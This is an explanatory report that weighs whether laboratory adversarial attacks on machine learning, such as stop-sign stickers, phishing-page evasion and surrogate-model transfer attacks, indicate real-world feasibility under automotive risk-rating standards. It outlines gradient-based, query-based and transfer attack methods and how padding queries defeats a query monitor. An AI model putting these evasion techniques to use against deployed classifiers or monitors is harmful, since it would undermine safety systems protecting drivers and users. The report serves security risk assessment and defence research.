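# Do laboratory attacks on machine learning show what real attackers can do?

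## What an attack feasibility rating is and what a laboratory attack shows

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to stop them. The field dates back at least to 2004, when researchers worked out how to get messages past spam filters that had learned from examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single archive between 2021 and July 2024. Companies that build machine learning into their products have to decide what those papers mean for them. Carmakers use an attack feasibility rating, which grades how easily someone could carry out a given attack, from very low to high.

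Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti, and filmed it from a moving car. Their image classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried that method and two others on four production cars. Two of their sticker designs hid a stop sign from one car model every time, but everything else they tried failed. An engineer rating the feasibility of this attack on a new car has to weigh both results, and it isn't obvious what rating they support.

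### How the attacks work

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that engineers set by training rather than by hand. To train a road sign classifier, they give it labelled photographs, measure the error in its answers, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They find that direction from the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would grow if that parameter increased slightly.

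An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. With the parameters held fixed and the pixels treated as the numbers to adjust, the gradient gives the small change to the picture that most increases the error. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Two research groups arrived at this method independently in 2013, by NIST's account. Researchers call an attack of this kind gradient-based, and they use the word evasion for getting any altered or harmful input past a finished model. (Tampering with the data that a model learns from is poisoning, a separate problem.)

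Eykholt and colleagues start from a formula that makes the trade-off visible. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the photograph of the stop sign, f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, a 45 mph speed limit. J measures how far the classifier's answer is from that wrong label. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping it small.

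That is enough to attack a digital image. A sticker for a real street sign is harder to design, because the camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't alter the background, and printers get colours slightly wrong. So the team averaged J over many photographs of the sign under different conditions, confined the change to sticker-shaped patches, and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

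All of this requires the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which NIST defines more broadly to include the training data and the model's design. According to NIST, the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. That is a different purpose from predicting what a typical criminal will do.

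An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, or nothing at all, and has two main ways to work without the gradient. One is a query-based attack, which relies on trial and error. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker makes many small changes to the input and estimates the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search for the boundary where the label changes and follow it. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make to an online service with no limit on use, but against a car each one could mean printing a new sticker and driving past it.

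An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without getting any answers from the target. They build a white-box attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model that they own and can inspect, and then use the result on the real target. This sometimes works because models trained for the same job tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Wang and colleagues took this approach with two widely used object detectors as surrogates, because carmakers do not publish their models. Success on the surrogate does not guarantee success on the target, so the attacker has to try the attack on the target to find out whether it works.

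A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and method. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can alter. This distinction is useful for the stop sign, because the person with the stickers may know nothing about the car but can alter the sign.

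### What the rating is for

Rating an attack's feasibility is one step in a longer procedure. For road vehicles, the procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps. Analysts list the ways an attack could harm road users and rate each harm from negligible to severe, considering safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. They trace the paths by which an attacker could cause the harm and rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. They combine the harm and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares (for example, with an insurer) or retains the risk.

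The feasibility rating alone can determine whether a company accepts a risk or does engineering work to reduce it. In the standard's example table, a harm rated "major" gets a risk value of 1 if feasibility is very low and 4 if it is high. The company might accept a risk of 1, but a risk of 4 probably calls for engineering work.

The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open and offers three examples. One looks only at the route of attack (network, adjacent, local or physical), and another uses the exploitability part of a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that both grade every attack requiring physical access as very low, however easy it may be in practice. For attacks of that kind, only the remaining method, attack potential, leaves room for what an experiment reveals about effort. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the points, and a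 higher total means a harder attack and so a lower feasibility:

- Elapsed time is how long an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Specialist expertise is the general skill required, from a layman's up to that of several experts together.
- Knowledge of the item is what the attacker must know about this particular product, and how closely its maker guards that information.
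- Window of opportunity is the access to the target that the attack takes, and how hard that access is to get.
- Equipment covers the tools, from things that anyone can buy to devices made to order.

For the stickers some of these look easy. A printer is standard equipment and most stop signs stand unguarded. Expertise and knowledge are harder to settle, and here the threat model of the published paper tends to creep into the rating. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, rated published attacks under the standard. Of the six in their physical-world group that used stickers, printed images or specially made objects, four came out as low risk because of their low feasibility, although most of the attacks in that low-risk class could do major or severe harm. All four had assumed white-box knowledge. (The team also dropped elapsed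 time from the calculation and took the attacker's distance as the window of opportunity, which gives some idea of how much latitude raters have.)

An attack may not need the inside knowledge that the experimenters had. The formula above came from a white-box experiment, but Wang and colleagues then used the same method to hide a stop sign from a car whose model they had never inspected. Rating the attack as requiring inside knowledge of the car would have been wrong for that car, though the experiment did not show that this rating would have done any harm for the others.

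Breier and Hou point out that the elapsed time and expertise an attack requires depend on what is already public. For the hardware attacks they study, the first attacker may need weeks or months of preparation, while a later attacker needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. Publishing an attack can therefore raise its feasibility rating even though the product has not changed.

### Could someone do it, and will anyone?

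The dispute over laboratory attacks depends on the difference between feasibility and likelihood. Feasibility is whether an attack could be done and how much effort it would take. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines it as the "ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding set of actions". Likelihood is the chance that somebody will attempt the attack and succeed in a given period, which requires a reason to attack as well as the means.

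None of the five factors in the car standard covers the attacker's motivation, although an older definition of *attack potential* included it. The method and the term come from older standards for evaluating the security of IT products. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes the definition in one of them, ISO/IEC 15408, as effort expressed in terms of an adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation". The car standard's analysis concerns "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent", so the analyst assumes that the attacker wants to do harm and assesses only how hard that would be.

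Some of the researchers closest to this work think the analysis should include motive. Evtimov, who helped make the stickered stop sign, later spent time at Microsoft examining machine learning products with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) concluded from that work that much less sophisticated attacks are currently more probable than adversarial examples. They advise analysts to weigh an attacker's potential gain against the resources the attack would take. Grosse and colleagues make a similar point about both attackers and defenders.

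An attack that takes less effort is more attractive, other things being equal, but an easy attack can still be very unlikely. The car standard expresses risk in terms of feasibility and harm alone, so an engineer who is sure that nobody will ever bother with stickers has nowhere to record that judgement. The engineer may be tempted to lower the feasibility grade instead, which would make a judgement about motive look like a measurement of difficulty.

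### Four grades of evidence

This report sorts the evidence into four grades by how close it comes to a real attack. The grades differ a little from the maturity scale in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The weakest evidence is success on a research model, as in the 2017 sticker experiment. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves. One misread the stickered sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames from the moving car. It was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures, and the team knew its parameters. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, soon ran two off-the-shelf detectors on the team's images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones.

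Their explanation was that a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene and frames it slightly differently each time. The word "currently" in the title was prudent, because the sticker team soon extended its method to one of those detectors. So a result of this grade shows that a type of model has a weakness, but it is poor evidence about systems that haven't been tested.

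A successful attack on a commercial product under test conditions is much stronger evidence, because the attacker can't choose the machine learning model. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination of car, sign and sticker design. Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs.

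The overall rate of 2 in 30 leaves out differences between the cars that matter for a rating. Only two of the four cars could recognise stop signs at all, and one of those was vulnerable to two of the six designs, so the overall rate is not the relevant number for its owner. However, the test measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it would have driven through the junction, and it did not show how the stickers would perform at 30 mph in the rain.

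In a field demonstration, researchers attack a product in real use, without malice. In one of NIST's examples, researchers trained a copy of the model behind ProofPoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. The attack has to work against the product as customers use it, including any other defences around the model. But the attackers are still specialists testing whether the attack is possible, and NIST notes that the field demonstrations it lists did not lead to attacks in the wild.

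An observed attack is one that a malicious party is known to have carried out. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many by people seeking pandemic unemployment benefits. The attackers wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. It is not clear from this count how many succeeded, but federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had passed the service's checks with fake driver's licences and wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

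Evidence of this last grade establishes motive, which no experiment can do, but only for the attack that took place. People can put on a wig without computing a gradient, so a record of them doing so is no direct evidence about attacks that use printed stickers computed on a surrogate model.

The grades of evidence also don't closely match effort, which is what the feasibility rating is supposed to measure. A criminal gang may spend months on an attack that then counts as observed, while a student may fool a research model in an afternoon. Risk assessors therefore disagree about how much each grade should change the rating. For the stop sign, they have to decide whether the 2017 result should have changed it at all, and whether one susceptible car model is enough to raise it for a car that nobody has tested.

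## The view that published attacks overstate the practical risk

On one view, the 2017 stop sign result should hardly change the engineer's rating. People who hold this view accept that the attacks work in the experiments. But they think the experiments give attackers knowledge and access that real ones would struggle to get, and that someone who wanted to cause the same harm would find an easier way. Some of these critics helped build the field. Ian Goodfellow, whose team introduced one of the standard gradient-based attacks, co-wrote an early statement of the view, and Kevin Eykholt, who led the stop sign experiment, co-wrote a later one.

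### Rules that few real attackers would follow

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at how researchers test defences. Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed set up the same contest. The attacker receives an ordinary input x with its correct label y, and may add any change δ whose size stays under a limit ε. The attacker then looks for

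δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ < ε

L is the model's error, so δ* is the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The stop sign formula balances the size of the change against the attack's success, while this formula puts a hard limit on the size. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, and the usual reason for the limit was that people should not notice the change.

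They then looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack but could attack only with an invisible change, and "were unable to find a compelling example". Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera whatever works. A subtle change can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but if it fails the attacker can try an obvious one.

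Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether an attacker would bother using machine learning against a stop sign. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise, and it works in any light, from any angle and against any model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones.

This is a good argument about which attack people would choose, but it doesn't show that the harm is hard to cause. Knocking the sign down could cause the same harm, and its feasibility would be high under the car standard. An engineer who accepts the argument should worry less about stickers but just as much about cars that run stop signs. A fallen sign also affects human drivers, who could still read a sign with stickers on it. Stickers are therefore probably the worse choice against a car with an attentive driver, but the better one for an attacker who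 wants only automated cars to fail.

### Evidence from companies and contests

Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had inside information for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, because their team included staff of Meta, Norton's research group and the security firm Robust Intelligence as well as academics. They mainly argue that an attacker has to beat a whole system, and that the model is only one part of it.

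Their first case is Facebook's defence against spam. Suppose somebody wants to post a pornographic image with a link that lures users to another site. Research papers usually assume that a single classifier inspects the image and that the sender sees at once whether it passed. At Facebook the post has to get through four layers. The first tries to detect whether a script is acting, which obstructs attacks that need many queries in quick succession. The second checks whether the account or permission behind the post is genuine, because most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting very fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using models of the kind that researchers attack.

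The attacker also learns little from failing. A blocked sender usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A separate step then determines the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or wait and see. The same post can get different responses at different times. Query-based attacks need clear feedback, but the feedback here is delayed, vague and inconsistent.

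The case describes how Facebook built its system but gives no figures for how many attackers get through each layer. It is also mostly about spam at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but argue that few will bother because a single spam post earns little. That argument doesn't cover someone who posts one intimate picture to harass the person in it, which is one of Gilmer and colleagues' own examples. Such a person may own a genuine account and need only one post, so stopping them would depend mostly on the content classifier.

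To find out what evasion looks like in practice, the team first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. The team then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to identify the logo, compare the page's appearance with that of other pages and look for login forms. It combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing, and human analysts look at the page when the score is inconclusive. The team looked only at pages imitating the 40 most-targeted domains. In July 2022, the score was inconclusive for 9,174 of those pages.

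Two authors went through screenshots of these pages looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The pages they discarded were simply unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 candidate pages relied on simple tricks. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12), stretched the logo (11), included several forms or images (10), put patterns in the background (8), garbled words such as "log in" (6) or masked part of the page (3). These counts add up to 147, so many pages combined tricks. None of the tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have distorted text for decades to defeat software that reads words in images.

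*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* concludes that attackers use low-effort methods that are unlikely to come from gradient computations. The paper does not claim to prove this, since a finished page seldom reveals how it was made, and it ends with the words "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" The authors put all 100 screenshots on the paper's website so others can check how they sorted them.

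Their third case is a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Contestants could rewrite a page's code as long as the page looked the same. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and an evasion counted if that probability fell below 0.1. Four teams got every page past every detector, so the number of queries decided their ranking.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
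|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

Researchers often measure the resources an attack uses by counting queries. The winners used the fewest queries but may have put in the most labour. Two people working for 42 days make 84 person-days, seven times the 12 of the single person who came third (the paper says eight times). The 84 is an upper limit, because nobody outside the team knows how hard the winners worked before day 31. The fourth team seems to have automated its attack, using thousands of queries to save labour. An analyst who has to score elapsed time and expertise can't work out either from a query count.

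The scoring also influenced the methods. The winners said they first thought of copying the detectors through model extraction, in which an attacker records a model's answers to many inputs in order to imitate it. They dropped the plan because it would have taken too many queries to win, and relied on expert knowledge of web pages instead. The contest is therefore good evidence that experts can beat such detectors without gradients, but much weaker evidence that they would avoid gradients if queries didn't affect the score.

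An appendix describes a similar contest from 2020 that used malware. The best defence stopped 77% of the malicious programs that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector, mainly by embedding each malicious program inside another one.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. Nearly 80% tested a model alone, without the processing around it, and 27% did not mention cost. Only 20% experimented on real systems, even counting widely used public models such as the object detector YOLO. None tested a system like those in the first two cases, where ordinary users can't see the model's output or even tell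 that a model is at work.

These figures show that the literature mostly studies targets unlike the ones attackers face. It would take an experiment to show that the attacks fail on the real targets, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. Its authors consider it legitimate for researchers to assume an attacker who knows everything. They object to the consequences for a company with a limited budget.

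Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the gap to cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote that the main expense in a real attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable watermark, while computing an adversarial example is cheap. He added that many attacks that are more common already get past detectors, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that his group had never thought of beating a complete commercial product and had only wanted to show that some detection methods were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both men were right, because Berlin was talking about attacks at scale and researchers mostly study subtle ones.

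They recommend that analysts first estimate the likelihood of an attack by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the cost, and only then consider the damage. This departs from the car standard, which leaves motive out. An analyst who follows this advice would give the stickers a low risk value even after concluding that the stickers work.

### Access that attackers would first have to win

Eykholt now thinks the research community has judged attack papers too leniently. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers expect a defence to withstand every conceivable attacker, while an attack need only succeed under assumptions its inventors chose. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They cite the stop sign paper as a case where the attacker has "somehow gained extremely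 privileged access" to the model.

They examine in detail a 2023 attack by Xu and colleagues on a model meant to detect hospital staff opening patients' records without good reason. A dishonest doctor or nurse makes extra, innocent-looking requests so that the improper one no longer stands out. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's internals and either all or part of the log of who had opened which record. With the whole log, the improper request escaped detection 77% of the time and the extra requests 100% of the time. With only part of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%.

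Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues ask how a nurse would learn even 30% of the log. An average week's log held 82,498 requests, so 30% is about 24,700. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week. That estimate is rather low, since it counts one request per patient and ignores what colleagues do, but even ten times that number would be far short of 24,700. The people with access to the model's internals are the hospital's IT staff, and a corrupt IT worker could bypass the detector altogether.

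Papers that take this view repeatedly make the argument's last point, that an attacker with enough access to run the published attack often has enough access to do something simpler. This is persuasive for the hospital but less so for the stop sign, since Wang and colleagues fooled a production car without privileged access.

Attackers who have to query the target are also easy to notice. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues trained an image classifier and ran 100 trials each of a white-box and a black-box attack on it. Every trial succeeded, with the white-box attack averaging about 7 queries and the black-box attack 63. But successive queries were nearly identical, so the team added a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a query closely resembled a recent one. The white-box attack then succeeded in 41 of 100 trials and the black-box attack in 24. When the team also trained the model on adversarial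 examples, a standard defence, the attacks succeeded in only 7 and 13 trials. The monitor raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands.

An attacker can evade the query monitor by mixing in harmless queries. The monitor remembered the last 50 queries, and with enough harmless ones between the suspicious ones, the attack succeeded almost every time. The authors reply that this padding takes time and money, and that an attacker who misjudges how many queries the monitor remembers will reveal the attack. They also concede that someone could train a surrogate model on harmless queries alone and attack that offline. Monitoring offers much less protection against such a transfer attack, and an attack that puts stickers on a street sign may involve no suspicious queries to monitor.

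Access is harder to get in network security. A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts administrators to signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; first version 2023) presents an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker has to complete. The detection model reads features computed from the traffic, such as the length of the longest packet or the time between packets, rather than the raw traffic. An outsider can't edit these features directly and has to alter the packets to produce the desired values.

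To evade a network intrusion detection system, an attacker has to know or guess which features it uses. Some features can barely be changed, such as a flag that is either 0 or 1, and others depend on what the target's own computers send back. Changing the packets can also break the connection or disable the attack they carry. The alarms go to the administrators, so an outsider can't learn from the system's responses. elShehaby and Matrawy question why an attacker with enough control of the system to see its output would compute gradients instead of using trial and error.

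They also tested whether a model that is retrained every day is harder to attack. They trained three kinds of detector on a public dataset, computed gradient-based attacks against each one, and tried the same attacks again after one and two rounds of retraining. The simplest detector's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 15.0% on the first day and returned to 99.8% on the second. A small neural network recovered less completely. Under one of the stronger attacks, it missed half of the malicious traffic on the first day, about 10% after one retraining, and 14% after two.

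Missing 14% is still a serious failure for an organisation under attack. But the test gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and direct control of the features, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic, so a real attacker should do worse. They assumed that preparing the attack takes at least a day. Retraining would not reduce the success of an attacker who could recompute the gradients daily.

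Despite their title, they name three attacks that might work. An attacker can pad packets with random bytes, infer the system's reactions from side effects such as response times, or train a surrogate model on similar traffic. They find a problem with each. Random padding may make the traffic easier to detect, response times depend on much besides the detector, and the surrogate attack they examined assumed access to half of the target's training data. They still write that these attacks "could potentially be lethal". Retraining would probably not stop random padding, because the padding doesn't depend on the model's gradients.

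In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy argued in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that if gradient-based attacks are "not particularly practical" in network intrusion detection, resource-intensive defences against them are not worthwhile, and a simple design choice may be enough. After testing about 2,200 configurations, they recommend a small network with one hidden layer and about 30 features. Under a strong attack, this network misclassified fewer than 30% of adversarial examples, while larger networks trained on such examples misclassified more than half. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only attackers with full access, reasoning that a defence that withstands those should do better against weaker ones.

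However, they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers don't use gradients, as do Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues. The papers add new arguments about access, but their account of what criminals do relies heavily on one company's phishing pages from a single month, none of which was an attack on a network detector.

### The pages that nobody reviewed

That sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a page fooled the detector completely, the detector would have given it a low phishing score and let it through, and no analyst would have reviewed it.

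This matters because a gradient-based attack is designed to push the score as far as possible in the wrong direction. In the 2021 contest, an evasion counted only if the detector's probability fell below 0.1, and four teams achieved this with every page on every detector. Such pages would presumably have passed the commercial detector without an analyst seeing them. The 100 pages show what attackers do when they partly succeed, and attackers who fully succeed could be using different methods.

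A defender of the study can point out that attackers who can't query the detector would sometimes fail, so if many of them were computing gradients, some of their failures should have ended up among the pages the detector was uncertain about. But the researchers picked out candidates by eye and could have missed pages whose changes were too small to notice. The study is therefore some evidence against the idea that gradient-based phishing was common in July 2022, but almost none against the idea that a few skilled attackers were doing it successfully. Finding those attackers would require collecting pages that the detector confidently passed and that victims or other companies later reported as phishing.

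## The view that a published attack proves feasibility

Skilled attackers who succeed leave few traces, so an engineer may wait a long time for evidence of them. Some people think a feasibility rating shouldn't depend on such evidence. In their view, a public demonstration by researchers proves that somebody can carry out the attack, so the rating should be high. The 2017 stickers would therefore have been enough to justify a high rating for attacks on stop signs. Attack researchers rarely state the view this bluntly, so the best case for it has to come from arguments they make for related purposes, such as defending the design of an experiment.

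### Rating an ability before anyone gets hurt

Engineers rate the feasibility of attacks on a new type of car before it goes on sale, when nobody can yet have attacked it on the road. If ratings depended on recorded attacks, every new kind of attack would be rated "very low" until someone used it. That might be tolerable for spam, because a company can tighten its filter after a bad week, but correcting a rating after a fatal crash is too late for the people in the car.

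Battista Biggio (2025) gives the same advice for machine learning in general. In *Wild Patterns*, the slides for a keynote at a security conference in October 2025, he recalls that attacks on machine learning "seemed a toy/academic issue" at first, and urges developers to envision attacks before they happen.

This is a good reason not to require a victim, but a weaker reason to give an attack a higher feasibility grade because it could kill. The car standard already counts harm separately, so raising the feasibility grade because of the harm counts it twice. Severity has a more legitimate role when the evidence would support either "low" or "medium". A wrong "low" does more damage where people can die, so it makes sense to choose "medium", but this doesn't justify "high".

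### Objections that did not last

The history of the field also supports this view. More than once, careful researchers concluded that a type of attack would not work, and someone soon made it work. In an early case from Biggio's slides, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried in 2013 to get malicious PDF files past two detectors. Their attack had a 50% success rate against a simple linear detector, but the most aggressive version they could think of beat a nonlinear one only 0.025% of the time. They suspected that the nonlinear calculation was too hard for an attacker to invert. That same year Biggio's group showed how to follow the gradient through such a calculation, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used that method to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

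The first doubt about attacks on image classifiers was whether they would work outside the computer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep neural networks by editing digital pictures, but an attacker can't edit the pixels inside someone else's camera. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. The simplest attack changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, and the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed pictures right, against 79.8% for unaltered ones. Subtler changes were less effective after printing and photographing. One method cut accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on the photographs.

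These were indoor photographs taken from roughly straight in front. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat of the experiment in which printing completely destroyed ordinary digital changes. When the attackers accounted for the printer's distortions in calculating the changes, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

The next doubt was whether attacks still work when the camera moves, and it started a well-known exchange. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a pattern which fools a camera at one distance will fail at others. They computed attacks on the detector YOLO, printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by one strong method and 65% of the unaltered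 ones. At a metre and a half, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The researchers also fixed larger versions to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong, and in one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in only two frames. They wrote that a car could handle such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

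Their title claimed more than their evidence supported. At the longer distance, the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. They acknowledged that their method wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. They also left open whether somebody could design a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

OpenAI answered that question within days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed the observation, finding that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% made the classifier recognise the cat again. He then computed a new picture while randomly rescaling, rotating and shifting it, looking for one change that worked on average across all these versions. The result fooled the classifier from varied distances and angles. "We were curious if a determined attacker could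 break it," he said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In the same article David Forsyth, who co-wrote the "no need to worry" paper, said the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed".

But Athalye had attacked a classifier with a picture of a cat, and Lu and colleagues had tested a detector with stop signs. The stickers that Eykholt's team presented that summer also fooled only classifiers. In October, after running two detectors on the team's videos, Lu and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

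Three of the four authors supplied some evidence two months later. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes filming three printed designs from a car. The two milder designs made little difference. The detector Faster R-CNN found the most heavily altered signs in 78 of 209 frames and an ordinary, smaller sign in 151 of 205. Attempts to confine the change to a small sticker mostly failed. In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported stickers that hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO until the camera was a few feet away, which the researchers thought was probably too late to brake.

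The full method followed in 2018. YOLO version 2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 places where it might report a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, therefore chose stickers that minimise

J = max P(s, b), over all cells s and boxes b

where P(s, b) is the probability the detector gives to a stop sign in box b of cell s. If the largest of these falls below the reporting threshold, 25% by default, the sign disappears. They averaged J over synthetic scenes that showed the sign in different positions and sizes and from different angles. Outdoors, YOLO missed a sign covered by an altered poster in 72.5% of frames and one with stickers in 63.5%. They did not test from a moving vehicle.

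Chen, Cornelius and colleagues had done so a few months earlier with Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter* (2018). They put a real stop sign and an altered one side by side in a car park and drove towards them at 5 to 15 mph, filming through the windscreen with a phone. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame.

| The altered sign was meant to look like | Frames | Seen as a stop sign | Seen as something else | Not seen |
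|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| A sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

A majority vote over these frames would have favoured the attacker. Defences that track an object across frames make the attack harder, according to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), but a carefully made pattern can still beat them.

This test came only nine months after the "no need to worry" paper. The fact that nobody has yet carried out an attack is therefore a weak reason to rate it as infeasible, particularly when the product will be in use for years.

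But the attacks that succeeded differed from the ones Lu and colleagues had dismissed. Kurakin's team had changed its pictures so little that the changes looked like faint noise at most. Chen's team printed whole new signs, and thought a trained observer might guess what they were for. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attacks on sign detectors generally need changes large enough for a camera to pick up, and these stand out on a plain sign. An obvious alteration gives the attacker less time before somebody removes it. Each of these teams also had full access to a model that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues doubted that many real safety systems use such a model, since few of them need to recognise sports balls. Tests on production cars have since given mixed results.

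### Secrecy as a defence

The main remaining obstacle is access to the model, which people who hold this view consider minor. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption on similar grounds in their 2017 stop sign paper. They wrote that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of a car's model, and that building defences requires knowing what powerful adversaries can do. Eykholt later criticised the assumption.

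Experiments with surrogate models supported this argument. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind without using any knowledge of its design or training data. They sent it synthetic inputs, trained a surrogate model on its answers, and computed adversarial examples on the surrogate. The target got 84.24% of these examples wrong. Models hosted by Amazon and Google got 96.19% and 88.94% wrong. The surrogate doesn't need to be the same type of model as the target. In the Amazon and Google tests described in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers didn't know what technique either company used, and concluded only afterwards that Amazon's was logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network.

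However, the researchers attacked models they had created on their own accounts, not other people's products. Customers train that Google service on their own data, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes it from the ready-made image recognition service, which Google trained.

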